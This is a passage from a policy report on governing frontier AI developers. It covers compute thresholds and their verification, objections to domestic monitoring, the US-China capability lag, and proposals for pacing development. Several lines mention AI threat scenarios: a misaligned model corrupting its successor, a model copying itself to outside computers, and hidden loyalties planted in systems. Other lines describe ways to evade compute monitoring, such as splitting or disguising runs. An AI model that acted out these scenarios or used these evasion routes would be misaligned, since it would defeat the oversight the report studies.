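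Several proposals would use other evidence to make up for the missing independent provider. Heim and colleagues suggested rewards for whistleblowers, direct inspections, and rules like those for corporations that run their own banks. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) focus mainly on treaties between governments, but say many of their methods would also work domestically. Inspectors would count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to make sure none are removed. The operator would log everything the chips did, and the inspectors would check the log, partly by rerunning some of the jobs on computers that both sides trusted.

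A lab can show that it has not hidden a large training run by accounting for most of its compute. A lab with 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If it can prove what it did with 200 million of them, 16 million are unexplained. Even at full speed, those would produce less than 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so the lab cannot have hidden a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in that period. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that chips issue a receipt for each job, so that a company could prove how it used its chips without revealing its code.

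Most of these technical methods need years of development, according to Scher and Thiergart. Inspections could begin at once, but only if the company let inspectors in, and in the United States they would raise constitutional questions. The software that Rahman and Tajdari tested relies on the chip's readings, which an owner could forge, so it would need tamper-proof hardware to be trustworthy in a developer's own data centre.

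One way around forgery is to measure the chip from outside. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, running a model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. They also tried disguising the training, which slowed it by between 28 and 69 per cent, a serious drawback for a company in a race. The method does not rely on the owner's honesty, but it needs physical access, probably with continuous monitoring on site, and nobody has shown that it works on a whole data centre.

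Better measurement would solve only part of the problem. The leading American developers openly train enormous models, so a regulator that confirmed this would learn little about whether a model was misaligned or what it was doing inside the company. For these developers, a compute threshold is most useful as a trigger for other duties, such as safety tests, security standards or outside audits. Belfield favours this approach and points out that the burden would be light, because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, each only once or twice a year.

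### Small models, split training and the cost of running models

A compute threshold would miss small specialised models, and Egan and Heim acknowledged that some drug discovery models could help someone design a chemical or biological weapon. They left these to other safeguards because a threshold low enough to catch them would overwhelm the government with reports. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) also limit most of their methods to work that would occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months.

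Developers could also split a training run to avoid a threshold, as bank customers split their cash. They could move a half-trained model from one provider to another, or use several providers at the same time. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that providers could spot both if fewer than ten companies can host frontier training, as they assume, and if those companies check their customers and share anonymised reports of large jobs. Seferis and Fist do not expect to make split training impossible, but they would count it a success if a run that normally takes a few months took three years or more, because the frontier would have moved on by then.

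Sharing this kind of information is difficult because providers are competitors. Egan and Heim thought providers would need guidance on antitrust law before they could exchange it. If they don't share it, each provider sees only a customer of ordinary size. The sites in a split run also need to communicate less and less. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, whose developers trained it over the internet and synchronised the sites only once every 38 minutes. Scher and Thiergart conclude that inspectors facing a determined government might have to watch data centres with as few as 5,000 chips.

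But the gap between the threshold and the size of a frontier run matters. Heim and colleagues pointed out that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is 10<sup>26</sup> operations and a developer wants to use 10<sup>27</sup>, it has to split the run among more than ten providers with enough spare chips, without any of them noticing.

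A more basic difficulty is that a model's capability no longer depends only on the compute used to train it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning and test-time compute have become more important relative to pre-training, the first long stage in which a model learns from a mass of text. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trial and error. Test-time compute lets a finished model work longer on each answer. A regulator that counts only pre-training compute would underestimate some of the strongest systems.

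The amount of compute a company uses to run its models is also relevant to the dangers inside the company. It limits how many copies can work at once and how fast, so it roughly indicates the size of a swarm of agents or an automated research effort. Egan and Heim left this compute out of their scheme. BIS's November rule for Chinese customers covers it, because the rule's limit applies to the chips a data centre provides. A domestic rule with the same limit would reach any American company with 759 H100s, so it would need a much higher limit to cover only the frontier developers.

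Compute is therefore a poor measure of danger but an easy way to decide which models to examine. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly recommended that if governments use training thresholds at all, they treat them as a first filter. Officials can estimate a model's training compute before the run begins, and sometimes confirm it with the data centre operator, but they cannot tell from it how many people will use the model or how safely.

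### Rules abroad

The European Union already regulates by scale, without involving compute providers. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk", as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply to any company that puts such a model on the European market, whether it is based in San Francisco or Hangzhou. California and New York also use training-compute thresholds in their laws on frontier developers.

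The EU threshold is low by current standards. The lab with 100,000 H100s could reach it in three and a half days. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the threshold is fixed, while the compute used for frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about 20 months. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, as Al Ramiah and colleagues note, but it does not adjust automatically.

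The Act also shares a weakness with in-house checks, because developers calculate their own training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that neither the EU nor the other governments it examined had an independent technical means of verifying the figure or detecting undeclared runs. European officials who doubt a figure can demand documents, but they cannot measure the compute themselves. And because the duties start only when a model enters the European market, a model that a company keeps for its own use in the United States may never come under them.

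China also regulates its own developers, but based on the public reach of their services rather than the compute behind them. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. This approach suits a government concerned about what its citizens read. The measures do not apply to companies that develop models without offering them to the public in China, so a Chinese laboratory could use a very powerful model internally without registering it under them.

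## The case against monitoring domestic developers

A compute threshold only determines which developers officials will monitor. Monitoring could range from collecting an annual report on a company's compute to requiring a licence before each training run, and opponents fear that a government that starts by requiring reports will end up requiring licences. These opponents include civil-liberties lawyers, libertarian and industry writers, and some AI researchers. They argue that monitoring would give the state a means of surveillance and coercion, protect the largest firms from competition, slow the country that leads in AI, and distract from defences that would work better.

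### Surveillance through the data centre

Amazon, Microsoft and Google have designed their cloud services so that customers can keep their data secret even from the provider. Customers can encrypt what they store, and "confidential computing" hides the data while the chips process it. Lu (2025) argues in *Compute Monitoring* that a badly designed rule would undermine these protections.

Lu's main example is the Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal, under which a provider's duty to report a foreign customer's training run depended partly on what the model might be able to do. A provider cannot tell that from its billing records, so it would have to examine the model or its training data, and it might have to build a way around its own encryption to do so. Officials could later use that back door against other customers, for purposes unrelated to AI. Lu thinks parts of such a scheme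 would be unconstitutional.

The government once tried to control encryption software in a similar way, as the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan recount in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Officials feared that criminals would use the software, so they restricted its export, proposed compulsory back doors and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and the executive branch eventually rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

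Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that a government trying to contain dangerous capabilities could stop at modest rules. They argue that rivals can match a leading model within months, so officials would soon want to restrict open-weight models, and then ordinary customers' access to the strongest closed models. They ask supporters to say in advance where they would draw the line.

Some people in AI policy expect very intrusive measures. The forum post *No, No One Is Actually Proposing a Global Surveillance State* quotes one who saw no plausible future after human-level AI without "global surveillance or globally centralized power". Some more cautious supporters of compute governance also see a danger. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, acknowledges that governments could use control over compute to entrench authoritarian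 rule.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government punished Anthropic, which had refused to let it use Claude for domestic surveillance. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the later dates from a court opinion. Hegseth met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that Claude posed a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

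The Pentagon argued that a private company could not dictate how the military used its tools in an emergency, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. Anthropic replied that current models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance would violate people's rights.

Two federal courts have since disagreed. In August Judge Rita Lin in California found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. She wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (Outlook Business, *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic*). In September the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might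 alter Claude's design to stop it performing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expected the court to agree because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

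This was a contract dispute, and nobody was monitoring Anthropic's compute. The designation kept Claude out of defence work but let Anthropic go on serving other customers. An agency that could refuse permission to train could have made a much stronger threat, because it could have stopped the company from building its next model. The dispute is good evidence against giving one official that power. It is weaker evidence against a duty to report, since Hegseth needed no information about Anthropic's chips to act against the company, and the Commerce Department needed no monitoring scheme to restrict Anthropic's models under export law in June.

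The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported Anthropic in court. In *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), it welcomed the California ruling but objected that a few powerful people were setting the limits of surveillance in private contract talks. It wants Congress to set those limits by law. EFF was writing about surveillance, but its complaint also applies to unmonitored AI developers. If nobody outside a company can see how it uses its strongest models, the public depends on that company's goodwill.

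Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has warned that an imbalance of power between individuals and government could end in a totalitarian state. *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost It at Compute*, in Tech Policy Press, argues that he overlooks the power of the few companies that control compute. Both dangers are real. The appeals court's worry that a supplier might secretly change the military's models resembles the coup scenario in which a company hides loyalties in the systems it sells. An elected leader could also take control of every developer through a monitoring body and use their models against opponents. Outside scrutiny makes abuse by companies less likely, but the danger of abuse by government grows with every power the body has to stop or punish a company.

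### Large firms and open research

Many compliance costs are fixed. Suppose that lawyers, auditors and record-keeping cost a developer $5 million a year. That would equal 0.1 per cent of the compute spending of a company that spends $5 billion on compute, but a quarter of the total budget of a start-up with $20 million.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of exploiting this effect through "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blames it for state rules that he thinks are damaging start-ups. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, written by critics of licensing after the June order, quotes him and suggests that Anthropic might see even that order as a partial win, because it set a precedent for licensing models. GovAI's authors recognise a similar problem in their own field. They disclose that several of the 2024 paper's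 19 co-authors worked at OpenAI, and call suspicion of bias "healthy".

Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that rules leaving only a few developers could also make AI less safe. Many products would depend on the same models, so an attacker who found a flaw in one model could exploit it in every product that uses it. Worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s because so many computers shared the same flaws. Only employees of the remaining companies would have the deep access that some safety research needs.

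A high threshold addresses much of the complaint about costs. A start-up that rents 1,000 H100s would stay far below 10<sup>26</sup> operations and owe no reports. By the time it could train at that scale, the reports would cost little compared with the chips. But officials would have to raise the threshold as compute becomes cheaper, or the rule would gradually reach smaller developers. Large firms do not all want more regulation, either. The software trade group BSA, whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Oracle, lobbied to narrow the 2024 cloud proposal.

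The argument about open research is strongest against licensing. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so a licensing agency would have to decide in advance which models researchers could publish. A duty to report training runs would leave that choice to the developer. Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers among the measures that both they and people more worried about AI can support. They mainly object to rules that let officials block a model.

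### Slowing the country that leads

BSA's comments describe how even a rule aimed at foreign customers could burden American companies. Providers would have had to check every customer's ownership, sometimes by reading documents in several languages. Foreign competitors would not have had to do this, and a customer facing a wait for approval could have switched to one of them. BSA (2024) still supported know-your-customer checks aimed at the most capable models and suggested a reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

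Other critics worry more about unpredictable government. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* predicts that companies will hold back new models if officials can withdraw them without explanation. It calls for Congress to pass a law with clear standards and put civilians in charge of it. In *Executive Orders on AI*, written for the free-market Mercatus Center, Mehra (2025) objects that President Biden based his reporting duties for developers on a law meant to secure supplies of goods for national defence.

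Some opponents of domestic rules accept export controls. The journalist Derek Thompson can understand either treating AI as a normal technology and letting Nvidia sell powerful chips to China, or treating it as abnormal and restricting what American companies may sell. In reply, Kapoor and Narayanan oppose strong restrictions at home but accept chip controls as "a modest intervention", since countries often restrict sensitive exports. Their acceptance is lukewarm because they think the controls do little to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, and they object to using such controls to deny capabilities to others in the long run. BSA likewise wanted to narrow the checks on foreign customers rather than abolish them.

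The harm a domestic rule does depends on how long it delays a model. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that economic benefits arrive over decades, because organisations have to change how they work before a new technology helps them. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity. If AI follows that pattern, a few weeks of safety tests would do very little economic harm. Clear rules can also encourage investment. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of small drones, whose use grew quickly after American regulators settled the rules in 2016. A delay could matter more in military competition, where a few months may decide which government gets a capability first.

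### Building defences in society

Resilience is a society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Its supporters would spend less effort on limiting who has powerful AI and more on making attacks fail. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, favour a broad set of defences and write that resilience, "the most neglected component today, must become central".

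A terrorist who gets instructions for a biological weapon from a model must still buy materials, get access to laboratory equipment and acquire practical skill. A government can make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders, and can track dangerous materials, without knowing which model gave the advice. For cyberattacks, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend paying people to report flaws and giving AI testing tools to hospitals, schools and power companies. Automated tools have found software flaws faster than people for years. Although anyone could download these tools, they became mainly defensive because defenders used them too and knew their own systems better.

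Measures such as DNA screening have a clear advantage over controls that depend on the developer, because they work whether the attacker used an American model, a Chinese one or a stolen copy. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, accepts that such attackers exist and that one attack could be catastrophic, but still rejects a strategy of restricting access to models.

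The difficulty is that resilience takes time to build. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the federal government has done little to build it, and that doing so needs money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies. Meanwhile, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky warn in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that American infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. AISI's Zero Energy test involved no active defenders, so it does not refute the claim that defenders will benefit in the long run, but it suggests that badly defended organisations could suffer first.

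Monitoring can help here, because defenders need to know what is coming. In December Anthropic and OpenAI chose to tell the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography before announcing them. A reporting duty would make such notice mandatory. Kapoor and Narayanan include early-warning systems among their resilience policies. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also want to measure progress towards AI that improves itself, and the companies hold some of the best evidence on that.

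Resilience also does less to stop a misaligned model from corrupting its successor within the company, since no hospital or DNA supplier is in a position to intervene. Kapoor and Narayanan worry about this less than many safety researchers do, because they expect people to stay in control of AI and think harm comes mainly from deployment. People who doubt this view will want outsiders in the company watching internal use before the damage spreads, but those who accept it will see little need for that.

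### Limits on a monitoring body

Lu would limit compulsory reports to objective figures, such as how much processing power a customer used and for how long. Providers would not have to give opinions about a model or decrypt anything. These narrow reports are hard to abuse, but, like customer checks, they reveal little about the internal dangers that worry many safety researchers.

Limits on how long providers keep records involve a similar trade-off. BSA wanted identity records deleted after 90 days instead of two years, partly because stored personal data attracts thieves. But a 90-day limit would make it harder to trace a training run that a developer had spread over a year.

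Independent auditors could look further without giving the government a company's code. They would examine the models and internal logs, and tell the regulator whether the company had met its obligations. METR's reviews of Anthropic are a voluntary version of this, subject to Anthropic's redactions. A law could let auditors send their full findings to the regulator even if the company objected. If developers chose and paid their own auditors, they could replace strict ones, so someone else would need to assign the auditors.

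Cryptography might reduce what developers have to disclose. *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* (Weyl, Evans and White, 2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs, which can show, for example, that someone is old enough to buy alcohol without revealing their birth date. A developer might similarly prove that its training runs had stayed below a limit. A commenter on the forum post about global surveillance objected that the post's evidence for privacy-preserving monitoring was closer to a research project than to a method ready for use.

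The law could also require officials to get a judge's approval before demanding code or model weights, or ordering a company to stop a training run. The Pentagon dispute shows why the approval should come first. Judge Lin's August ruling came almost six months after the designation. Anthropic also complains, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. For emergencies, such as a model copying itself to outside computers, the law could allow a temporary order that expires after a few days unless a judge extends it.

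Judges may still defer to the government on national security, as the appeals court's majority did. The court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance usually hears only from the government. A court for AI cases would be a stronger check if it also heard the company's lawyers and had its own technical advisers. Congress could reduce the temptation to misuse reports by sending them to a civilian agency that buys no AI for the military and barring that agency from sharing them with officials who negotiate contracts.

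## How large the American lead is, and whether it can be spent on safety

Opponents of domestic monitoring fear that it would make the United States lose its lead in AI, while many supporters of export controls want to use that lead to make time for safety work. Both positions assume that the lead is substantial. The second also assumes that a developer can slow down if its Chinese rivals are far enough behind.

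### Who has the computing power

The United States and China together hold about 90 per cent of frontier computing power, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, and most of it is American. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share at about 75 per cent and the Chinese share at about 15 per cent in March 2025, a ratio of five to one. The ratio is rough because the dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI computing power, and Chinese owners had good reason not to disclose machines that used restricted chips. The dataset also assigns machines to the country where they are located, so chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia count as Malaysian, although they help to build Chinese models.

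The United States has an even larger lead in investment. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI there, 23 times the $12.4 billion they put into AI in China, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). These figures leave out government spending, and China is ahead in energy infrastructure, which data centres need.

### How many months behind China is

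Researchers usually express the gap between American and Chinese models as a lag. They take the best Chinese model and measure how much earlier an American model first did as well on the same tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time China will need to match today's best American model, a forecast that depends on guesses about chips, talent and how much AI speeds up research.

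Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, according to an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months.

The latest estimate is shorter. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated the lag on 3 December using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, led the index with 368.

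The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. It then grew by a day every day, because no better open-weight model appeared. Estimates therefore tend to understate the lag if made on the day of a Chinese launch and overstate it if made just before one. Raschka also compared only models that the public could use, and companies in both countries may have better private ones.

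General indexes may understate the lag in dangerous skills. Woodward and Rogoyski describe tests that British and American government testers ran on Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. On 41 recent flaws in V8, a widely used piece of browser software, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choosing, the most serious result, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so in six or seven.

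The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same help from them. One success in ten may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight model on its cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, lagged by six to seven months (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

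The estimated gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models were about four to six months behind on those with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on those with private ones. A likely reason is that public questions end up in training data, which raises scores without making a model more capable.

### How the gap has moved since 2023

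The research firm SemiAnalysis scored models against the best result of their time, which it set at 100. In 2023, Meta's open model Llama-2-70B scored 39.9, far below the 75.7 of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 had reached 94.1, close to the 95.5 of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Stanford reported a difference of 2.7 per cent between the best American and Chinese models, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. But a small difference in scores can represent a lot of time. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of eight points on its index since January 2026. That was a lag of about four months, or roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

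Researchers disagree about whether the gap has grown or shrunk since early 2025. *How far behind are open models?* found that it was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has since grown. On Raschka's measure it has shrunk, from 130 days at R1's release to 95 days for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measured the gap by the length of the tasks that models can complete. The best closed models handled tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones, and their task length was doubling every 5.5 months. The lag is the time a closed model takes to grow by that factor:

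log<sub>2</sub>(1.74) × 5.5 ≈ 4.4 months

Mozilla also found that open models were doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That is a long extrapolation from few models, and Amodei thinks American progress has been drastically faster since the summer of 2026.

Most of these estimates fall between two and ten months, and they show no consistent trend. Only the largest gap in Epoch's series reaches the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic hopes tighter controls could secure.

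### What the controls have added to the gap

Nobody knows how far behind China would be without the controls. Epoch's comparison starts in 2023, after the controls began, so it doesn't cover any earlier period. Chinese companies also have less money, which would hold them back anyway.

Simple arithmetic suggests why a large advantage in chips produces only a modest advantage in time. A developer with a fifth of the leader's compute can match the leader's current model once better algorithms have cut the compute required fivefold, provided it learns the same methods. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, which the estimates that Barnett cites put between three and 60, the wait in months is:

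12 × ln 5 ÷ ln *r*

This gives a lead of almost 18 months if *r* is three, eight months if it is ten and just under five months if it is 60. Halving the follower's compute again would add two to eight months. The calculation assumes that each country puts all its compute into one model, so it is only a rough estimate, but the results are close to the range Epoch observed.

Some restricted chips also reach China despite the controls. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, over a scheme to divert servers with restricted Nvidia chips to China. The case involves about $2.5 billion worth of servers. At $40,000 for each chip and its share of the server, that would buy 62,500 chips. That many H100s, running at 34 per cent of their rated speed, would perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 55 days. The charges are unproven, and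 the value of the servers in the case may not match the value of what reached China, but even part of that total would make a difference to a Chinese developer. Smuggled chips often leave no formal records, as Barnett points out, so one prosecution is weak evidence of how many others got through.

Chinese companies could legally rent chips until November 2026. The Chinese models in these comparisons came out before BIS's remote access rule could affect them, and data centres with existing Chinese customers have until February 2027 to obtain a licence. Any effect should begin to appear in Chinese models released later in 2027. If Chinese models haven't fallen further behind on private tests by then, either the rule has failed or rented chips mattered less than BIS thought.

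Chinese developers can also distill American models, which gives them some of the benefit of another company's expensive trial and error. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That July, Anthropic said distillation was helping Chinese rivals close the gap quickly, and called for tighter export controls (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

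Chip controls do little against distillation, because training on so little text takes few chips. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text), 16 million exchanges would be about a thousandth of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. A commenter on the forum LessWrong thought that American companies' own measures against distillation had already made Chinese companies fall behind. Raschka's figures don't support this, since Moonshot's lag at release fell between July and November.

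Domestic factories are, for now, the least helpful source of chips for Chinese developers. According to the analysis that Anthropic cites, Huawei's output is so far below Nvidia's that these developers must depend heavily on foreign chips, whether stockpiled, smuggled, rented or bought under licence. Better enforcement would therefore probably lengthen the American lead, though perhaps by months rather than years.

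### A lead over China and a lead over the company next door

Suppose an American developer is six months ahead of China's best company but only three weeks ahead of its nearest American rival. It finds a fault in a new model and wants eight weeks to fix it. The rival catches up after three weeks and is five weeks ahead by the time the developer has finished. The Chinese company is still more than four months behind, but that lead does not stop the developer from losing customers to its American rival.

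A group of developers can delay without being overtaken only for as long as its lead over the closest competitor that keeps going. If every American developer stops for the same eight weeks, their order does not change and the lead over China falls from about 26 weeks to 18. Together they could delay for up to six months before the Chinese company caught up. But if a developer five weeks behind the leader refuses to stop, the others can delay for only five weeks before it overtakes them.

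In this example, export controls would not let the developer acting alone delay any longer. Even if the controls doubled the American lead over China to a year, that developer could delay only three weeks without losing its place. American developers could jointly delay six months longer, but only if something made them act together.

Amodei wrote in November that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies said that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together.

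A company can take longer than three weeks if it is willing to fall behind. It would lose some customers and perhaps some staff, but a few weeks in second place might do little harm. Amodei thinks that leading also helps Anthropic's strategy of adopting careful practices that competitors then feel obliged to copy. He concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

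### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic provided a real test of whether a developer can use its lead for safety. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research into more capable AI.

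Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. It is almost half of the 93-day lag that Raschka measured. But a delay to one stage of development doesn't set the whole company back by the same amount, because Anthropic's researchers can continue their other work in the meantime with the help of existing models. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect.

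A waiting period does more because it applies again to each new model. Gould and Bostock's *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) uses the same forecasting model to estimate how long such a period would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The table shows their results beside Lifland's, which are for two earlier milestones.

| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
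|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for 60 days) |

These are medians from wide ranges, and the forecasts assume that AI research will soon speed itself up. Lifland's estimates for the longer wait also assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. If AI research depends more on human judgement, or on large training runs, the figures could be quite different. Gould and Bostock note that this measure would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for.

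Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate. Häggström supposed that six more generations of Claude might separate the start of runaway self-improvement from dangerous capability levels. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add up to 84 days.

Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is far too short for that, so Lifland wants an early pause in AI research and a serious attempt at an international agreement. If China refused, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing to it, so the lead is useful mainly as a fallback.

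Outsiders cannot easily check what Anthropic gave up. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader asked whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and moved its chips to later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a false announcement would probably prompt a whistleblower to come forward. The evaluators Anthropic has begun to let in could answer the question if they could see how the company used its chips from November to January and publish what they found.

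Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The company had gone public only 11 days earlier, in an offering that raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Investors may have valued caution, or they may have expected the delay to cost little. Their reaction to a longer delay, during which a rival released a clearly better model, would be stronger evidence of which it was.

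The episode shows that a leading developer will accept some delay without a law or an agreement requiring it. The delay was short enough to fit within a domestic lead of weeks or a few months, which is consistent with the example above. The lead-time argument would be better supported if other American companies matched the delay, or if Anthropic extended it after one of them pulled ahead.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

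OpenAI's answer, published the same day, was an agreement among developers. Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to show that their safeguards worked before crossing each limit, and the limits could rise as methods of control improved. Altman and Brockman argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding, and said they would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up that control (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

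If all the leading companies kept to such a limit, none could use it to pull ahead of the others, which would solve the problem of the three-week lead. Companies already seem open to the general idea. Karpf noted that Altman and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, both responded favourably to Amodei's September plan. But supporting the idea is easy until a limit stops a company from training a model, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to get every frontier developer to agree.

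The companies would first need a common measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better (Stanciuc, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, 2026). Perplexity is easy to calculate, but it reflects pretraining better than the later training stages that now account for much of a model's ability. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A developer could keep to the agreed score and still build a much more dangerous model.

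A limit that binds only American companies would also be short-lived. If they all stopped at today's level, Chinese developers would catch up in three months by Raschka's measure, or about seven by Epoch's average. American companies would then have to raise the limit or let China pass them. Catching up might take somewhat longer if Chinese developers rely heavily on distillation, because they would have no stronger American model to copy. Barnett thinks that a country that slows down alone risks falling behind, so lasting restraint of almost any kind needs international verification.

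The American lead is still long enough to try a joint delay of a few months. This would show whether American companies can check each other's compliance and whether extra time produces better safety methods. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to begin with domestic regulation, although its fuller plan starts with an international agreement. So far the companies have offered a voluntary delay and a proposal with no agreed measure, signatories or penalties, and nothing yet obliges them to delay.

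## Federal and state oversight of domestic developers: statutes and politics

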